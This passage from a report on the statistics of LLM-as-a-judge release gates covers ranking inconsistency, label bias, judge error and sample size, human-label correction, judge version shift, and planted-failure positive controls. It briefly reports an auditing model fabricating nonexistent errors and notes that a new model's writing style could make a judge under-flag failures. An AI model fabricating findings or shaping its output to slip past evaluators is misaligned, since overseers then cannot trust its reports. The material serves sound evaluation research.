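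The usual engineering checks all passed. The providers answered all 3,312 requests in the first run and all 100 replays, the answers had the right format, and the recorded model details did not change. These checks do not test whether the judge would give the same answers to repeated requests.

### Three causes

**Label bias.** In an early version, the judge answered A or B, with one letter meaning "correct". When Zhu and Zhang swapped the meanings and asked again, the ranking tended to reverse, with a median correlation of −0.63. In one case in 20, the judge's preference for a letter was strong enough to turn a 50% probability into about 80% under one labelling and 20% under the other. The preference differed between right and wrong solutions, so subtracting a constant would not have fixed it. Zhu and Zhang instead asked every question under both labellings and averaged the two answers on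 the log-odds scale, which cancelled most of the effect.

The judge failed the same-session test even with averaging. In 84% of problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, so there was little to rank. When the judge scored a solution twice, its estimate typically moved by 0.7 percentage points, well within the 3 points that the plan allowed. But the two closest solutions to a problem typically differed by only 0.00000003 points, so even these small shifts made the rankings unstable.

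The ranking was most consistent when the judge saw half of each solution, with a median correlation of 0.77. The median correlation was zero when the judge saw only a quarter, before the solutions had diverged. It was also zero when the judge saw the full solutions, including the answers. When the solutions were all right or all wrong, the judge then gave them nearly the same score.

Rounding differences between batches of requests probably explain why the failed replays gave different output for identical input, though Zhu and Zhang could not confirm this from outside. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only by one swap of neighbouring solutions.

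A ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, and a single swap makes the whole ranking count as different. On the same 100 replays, the judge put the same solution first 95% of the time and ordered 98.6% of pairs the same way. If the researchers had chosen the measure after seeing these results, they could have called the judge almost perfectly stable. They kept to the registered measure, but it was stricter than many uses require. A developer who only needs the best answer should test whether the judge picks the same one each time.

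### Why 748,000 calls would not have helped

The obvious way to reduce noise from an AI judge is to query it more often. Zhu and Zhang simulated this for the same-session test by treating the judge's estimates as true probabilities and drawing repeated yes-or-no answers from them. They ran 500 simulations at each sample size.

| Answers per measurement | Total calls | Standard error at 50% | Median rank correlation | Runs that passed |
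|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11,968 | 15.7 points | 0.33 | 0 of 500 |
| 100 | 149,600 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 0 of 500 |
| 500 | 748,000 | 2.2 | 0.57 | 0 of 500 |

More answers reduce the noise but leave the difference between the solutions unchanged. Reliably separating two probabilities near 50% that differ by 0.00000003 points would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ answers per solution, according to the unpaired formula. In 12 of the 32 groups, at least two solutions had exactly the same score, so no number of answers could reliably rank one above the other.

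The simulation applies only to these solutions. If the developer can choose items that differ more, repeated calls may work well.

### Other days, other providers and a private server

Zhu and Zhang at first attributed the changed rankings to something that happened overnight. To check, they sent the same 100 requests five times a day on two days. Two runs from the same day typically agreed on 80.5% of rankings, and two runs from different days on 80.0%. Over five more days, the figures were 81.5% and 81.0%. The judge was therefore about as inconsistent within a day as between days. Daily median agreement ranged from 78.0% to 82.5%, but they found nothing in the records that would identify a day with low agreement in advance.

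They then tried other providers. They also tried a model on a server they controlled, using software designed to give the same result whatever else is in the batch.

| Set-up | Same complete ranking |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 87.9% |
| OpenAI | 85.0% |
| Qwen | 77.5% |
| Mistral | 74.0% |
| Own server, no other load | 98.7% |
| Own server, eight other streams of requests | 89.3% |

Some providers return a "fingerprint", a code meant to identify the system that produced the answer, but it did not predict consistency. OpenAI's code took 19 values during one day's test, and answers with matching codes agreed slightly less often than answers with different codes. DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its code stayed the same.

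On the private server, disagreement rose from 1.3% to 10.8% under load, which Zhu and Zhang describe as an 8.4-fold increase. That figure excludes malformed rankings. The registered rule counts them as disagreements, which makes the rise 7.2% to 17.0%, or about 2.4-fold. Load clearly made this model less consistent, but the size of the effect depends heavily on whether malformed rankings count as disagreements. The experiment shows that load can cause such inconsistency, but not that it did so at the commercial providers.

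### Pilot, simulate, freeze

Zhu and Zhang recommend three steps before anyone registers a threshold:

1. **Pilot.** Send identical requests repeatedly to measure the noise floor, and measure how much the items to be judged differ from one another.
2. **Simulate.** Calculate how often the gate would pass a healthy judge and a degraded one. They suggest at least 90% for the healthy judge and at most 10% for the degraded one.
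3. **Freeze.** Register the threshold only if the gate can tell the two apart.

The simulation gives the gate's operating characteristic as a function of the judge's consistency instead of the model's behaviour rate. For the replay gate, the binomial formula is enough to calculate this. The table assumes the 100 requests are independent and uses a consistency of 65% as an example of a degraded judge.

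| Judge's true consistency | Passes if 99 of 100 must match | Passes if 74 of 100 must match |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (degraded) | under 0.1% | 4% |
| 80% (typical for the judge tested) | under 0.1% | 94% |
| 98.7% (own server, no other load) | 63% | over 99.9% |

The registered threshold failed both normal and broken judges, so it could not distinguish between them. Even the quiet private server would often have failed it. A pilot of about 1,000 calls, which cost around 3 yuan, eventually showed this, after the original project had made almost 53,000 request attempts.

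Lowering the threshold to 74 makes the gate a useful test of whether the judge has deteriorated, but it does not show that 80% consistency is good enough for the judge's job. A developer who needs 99% should improve the measurement instead of accepting what the current judge can achieve.

Combining several calls can make the judge more consistent. Zhu and Zhang simulated averaging each solution's position across repeated rankings. Two such combined rankings agreed exactly 94% of the time with three calls each, 98% with five and 99.9% with nine. Zhu and Zhang conclude that five to nine calls would make the strict gate passable. But five are too few, because a judge with 98% consistency has only a 40% chance of matching on at least 99 of 100 requests. A judge with 99.9% consistency has a more than 99% chance.

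The simulation also assumes that the judge has a stable underlying ranking and that its answers differ from it by random swaps. If the judge is equally likely to put either of two solutions first, their order in the combined ranking is still random. The developer should therefore test the combined ranking on real repeated calls, then register the number of calls and the rule for combining them. Calling the judge until two answers agree would hide the inconsistency without reducing it.

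### From rankings to yes/no grading

Most behaviour evaluations ask the judge whether a response shows the behaviour, which is easier to do consistently. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task design made the solutions hard to separate. Their evidence on label bias and near-identical solutions also comes from one judge and one kind of arithmetic problem.

A yes/no verdict is one decision instead of 45 comparisons, so its consistency is probably closer to the 98.6% for pairs than to the 78% for complete rankings. A release gate also averages many verdicts, so changes in opposite directions cancel out.

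Random changes still make the evaluation less sensitive, because in a paired design they add to the discordance rate. If the judge's inconsistency alone gave two models different verdicts on 1.4% of prompts, a non-inferiority test with a 2-point margin would need about 220 extra prompts.

Label bias is a more direct concern, because many yes/no judges also answer with a letter or a fixed word. Swapping the labels on a sample of responses measures the size of this bias. Borderline responses are like near-identical solutions, so the noise floor depends on how many the evaluation contains. A judge can also be consistently wrong, and rerunning it won't reveal that.

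### How judge errors increase the sample size

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of clean responses that it leaves unflagged. In the formula that Feng and colleagues use to move a gate's threshold, judge errors multiply any true difference between two models by sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the difference shrinks to 85% of its true value. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so this shrinkage alone increases it by about 38% (1/0.85² ≈ 1.38).

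That is the whole increase only if the verdicts' variance stays the same, which is roughly true for behaviours that occur about half the time. For less common behaviours, false alarms also increase the variance. The table uses the unpaired formula with a one-sided 5% significance level and 80% power.

| True rates | Judged rates | False alarms among the old model's flags | Prompts per model, perfect judge | Prompts per model, this judge |
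|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | 47.5% and 49.2% | 5% | 7,720 | 10,680 |
| 5% and 7% | 9.25% and 10.95% | 51% | 1,740 | 3,880 |
| 1% and 2% | 5.85% and 6.70% | 85% | 1,820 | 10,060 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 5.09% and 5.17% | 98% | 18,500 | 832,500 |

Judge error more than doubles the number of prompts needed to detect a rise from 5% to 7%. A developer who ignored judge error and used 1,740 prompts would have about 51% power instead of 80%.

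For rare behaviours, avoiding false alarms matters far more than catching every failure. In the third row, the evaluation would need about 8,230 prompts per model if the judge caught every failure but still wrongly flagged 5% of clean responses, and about 2,180 if it caught only 90% of failures but wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean responses. The developer can often get most of this reduction by having people, or a more careful judge, review the flagged responses.

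These figures assume that the judge makes the same errors on both models. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that unequal errors can reverse the measured difference, whereas equal errors only rescale it. Suppose the true rate rises from 5% to 7%, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the old model's clean responses but only 3% of the new model's. The judged rates are then 9.25% and 9.09%, so the worse model looks slightly better. A new model may well cause such a change simply by writing in a style that the judge is less likely to flag. As with other confounds, adding more prompts would not remove this bias.

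### Correcting a judge with human labels

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, solve the same formula for the true rate:

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

A judged rate of 9.25% becomes (0.0925 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 5%. Uncertainty about the judge's error rates adds uncertainty to this result, as it does to the adjusted threshold.

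Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, does not require separate error rates. The judge scores all the responses, people label a random sample of them, and the analyst uses the sample to correct the judge's average:

estimate = λ × (judge's average on unlabelled responses) + average of (human verdict − λ × judge's verdict) on labelled responses.

The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. If the judge is useless, λ is close to zero and the estimate is nearly the average of the human labels. The table compares ways of using 200 human labels when the true rate is 5% and the judge has the error rates above and also scores 1,740 unlabelled responses.

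| Use of the 200 labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Estimate the rate from a random sample, without a judge | 1.5 points |
| Measure the judge's errors on 100 failures and 100 clean responses, then solve for the true rate | 2.6 points |
| Combine a random sample with the judge's scores | 1.2 points |

The judge's uncorrected score has a standard error of only 0.7 points, but it is 4.25 points too high. Solving for the true rate removes this bias but greatly increases the uncertainty. For an uncommon behaviour, most of the added uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's false-alarm rate, so labelling more clean responses helps more than labelling more failures. Even with that allocation, 200 labels give a more precise estimate on their own than when used to correct the judge. Lee and colleagues found the same for all seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbots, although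 a judge did beat human labels alone on an easier benchmark.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares two models by applying prediction-powered inference to the difference between their scores on each prompt. When the judge scores many more prompts than people do, the share of human labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the judge's score differences and the human ones, so a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%. The method corrects for a judge that favours one model, as long as people label both models' responses to a random sample of the prompts.

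Labelling only the old model's responses and reusing the correction for the new one can make the comparison less accurate than the judge's raw scores. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example with two small models on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction shared between the models put it 33 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity added up to only 1.09 for Gemma, compared with 1.38 for Qwen, where 1 is no better than guessing.

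Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true value. Human labels therefore do not fully compensate for a very poor judge. Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and weakening the conclusion when these are low or differ between models. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns against applying a judge's error rates for one agent to another, because they can depend on the records the judge reads.

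For very rare behaviours, a random sample contains too few failures for either method to work well. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 200 labelled responses will usually contain none.

### When the judge itself is updated

If the developer scores the old model with one version of a judge and the new model with the next version, a change in the judge can look like a change in behaviour. The simplest protection is to save the old model's responses and have the new judge score both sets. A gate with a fixed ceiling has no old model to compare with, so the developer needs another way to check the judge.

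*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) checks for three kinds of change between two versions of a judge by having both score the same fixed items, called *anchors*. The 48 anchors were machine learning research proposals, including 12 with no known flaws and 12 with serious flaws. About 200 calls were enough for the check.

| What changed | Warning sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Scores bunch together | More than half are identical, or sound and flawed proposals score less than 0.3 standard deviations apart | Do not use the new judge |
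| Proposals change order | The versions agree with each other less than each agrees with itself on a rerun | Rescore everything or keep the old judge |
| Scores shift up or down | More than 10% of anchors cross the pass mark | Adjust the new scores using the anchors |

The study tested updates to three open models and found no support for the common belief that newer judges are stricter. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on the anchors, but on a wider set of proposals the difference was much smaller and could have been chance. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. Its average score had also risen, but someone who corrected only the average would have missed that the judge had almost stopped distinguishing between proposals.

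The three categories are less distinct than the table suggests. On the wider set, all three updates changed the order more than reruns did, including the Qwen update that Zhang and Yang treat mainly as a uniform shift. Zhang and Yang also settled on the thresholds after seeing much of the data. When they later applied the rules to the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the anchors correctly showed that the judge had become stricter but understated the effect. Verdicts at the pass mark changed for 12.5% of anchors and 33% of the wider set, and adjusting the scores reduced the wider set's figure to 19%.

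Forty-eight anchors can reveal a judge that has stopped working, but they are too few for a release gate on a rare behaviour. If the new judge flags none of 24 clean anchors, its false-alarm rate could still be almost 12%. As the earlier example showed, a 2-point change in that rate can hide a 2-point rise in the behaviour. Detecting an increase in false alarms from 3% to 5% takes up to about 1,180 clean anchors, and fewer if the two versions usually make the same mistakes.

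### Planted failures as a positive control

A *positive control* is a case where the evaluator knows the effect is present, so a negative result exposes a fault in the test. To check a judge this way, the evaluator can plant failures of known kind and severity among ordinary responses and count how many the judge detects.

Zhu and Zhang used this method to check whether their judge could detect errors. They gave it sets of ten solutions, one correct and nine with a planted arithmetic slip, which produced 3,060 comparisons of a correct solution with a faulty one. Although the judge had failed its gates, it did better than guessing. It ranked the correct solution higher in 79% of comparisons when the slip changed the answer by 0.1–1%, and in 99% when the slip changed it by 10–100%.

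The kind of slip mattered more than its size. For four of the five kinds, larger errors were no easier to detect. When off-by-one slips changed the answer by at least 100%, the judge preferred the correct solution in only 12 of 36 comparisons, below the 50% expected by chance. A single detection rate for all planted failures would have hidden this weakness.

Planted failures are also useful only if they resemble real ones. If they are more obvious, the developer will overestimate the judge's sensitivity and underestimate the sample size needed. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) planted errors in documents and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them. The model missed the most plausible errors most often and also reported errors that were not there. Detection was unreliable even with single documents and collapsed when the model checked many at once. The study ran each condition only once, but its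 results are a reason to test the judge with the same batch size as the real evaluation. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points takes roughly 140 planted failures of each important kind.

A developer can test the whole release gate in the same way before relying on it for a real release. The developer draws two separate sets of 1,740 responses from the old model, whose behaviour rate is 5%, and replaces 35 clean responses in one set with known failures, which raises that set's true rate to about 7%. The difference test should detect this rise in about 80% of repeated draws if the judge is accurate, but would detect it in only about half with the judge from the earlier example.
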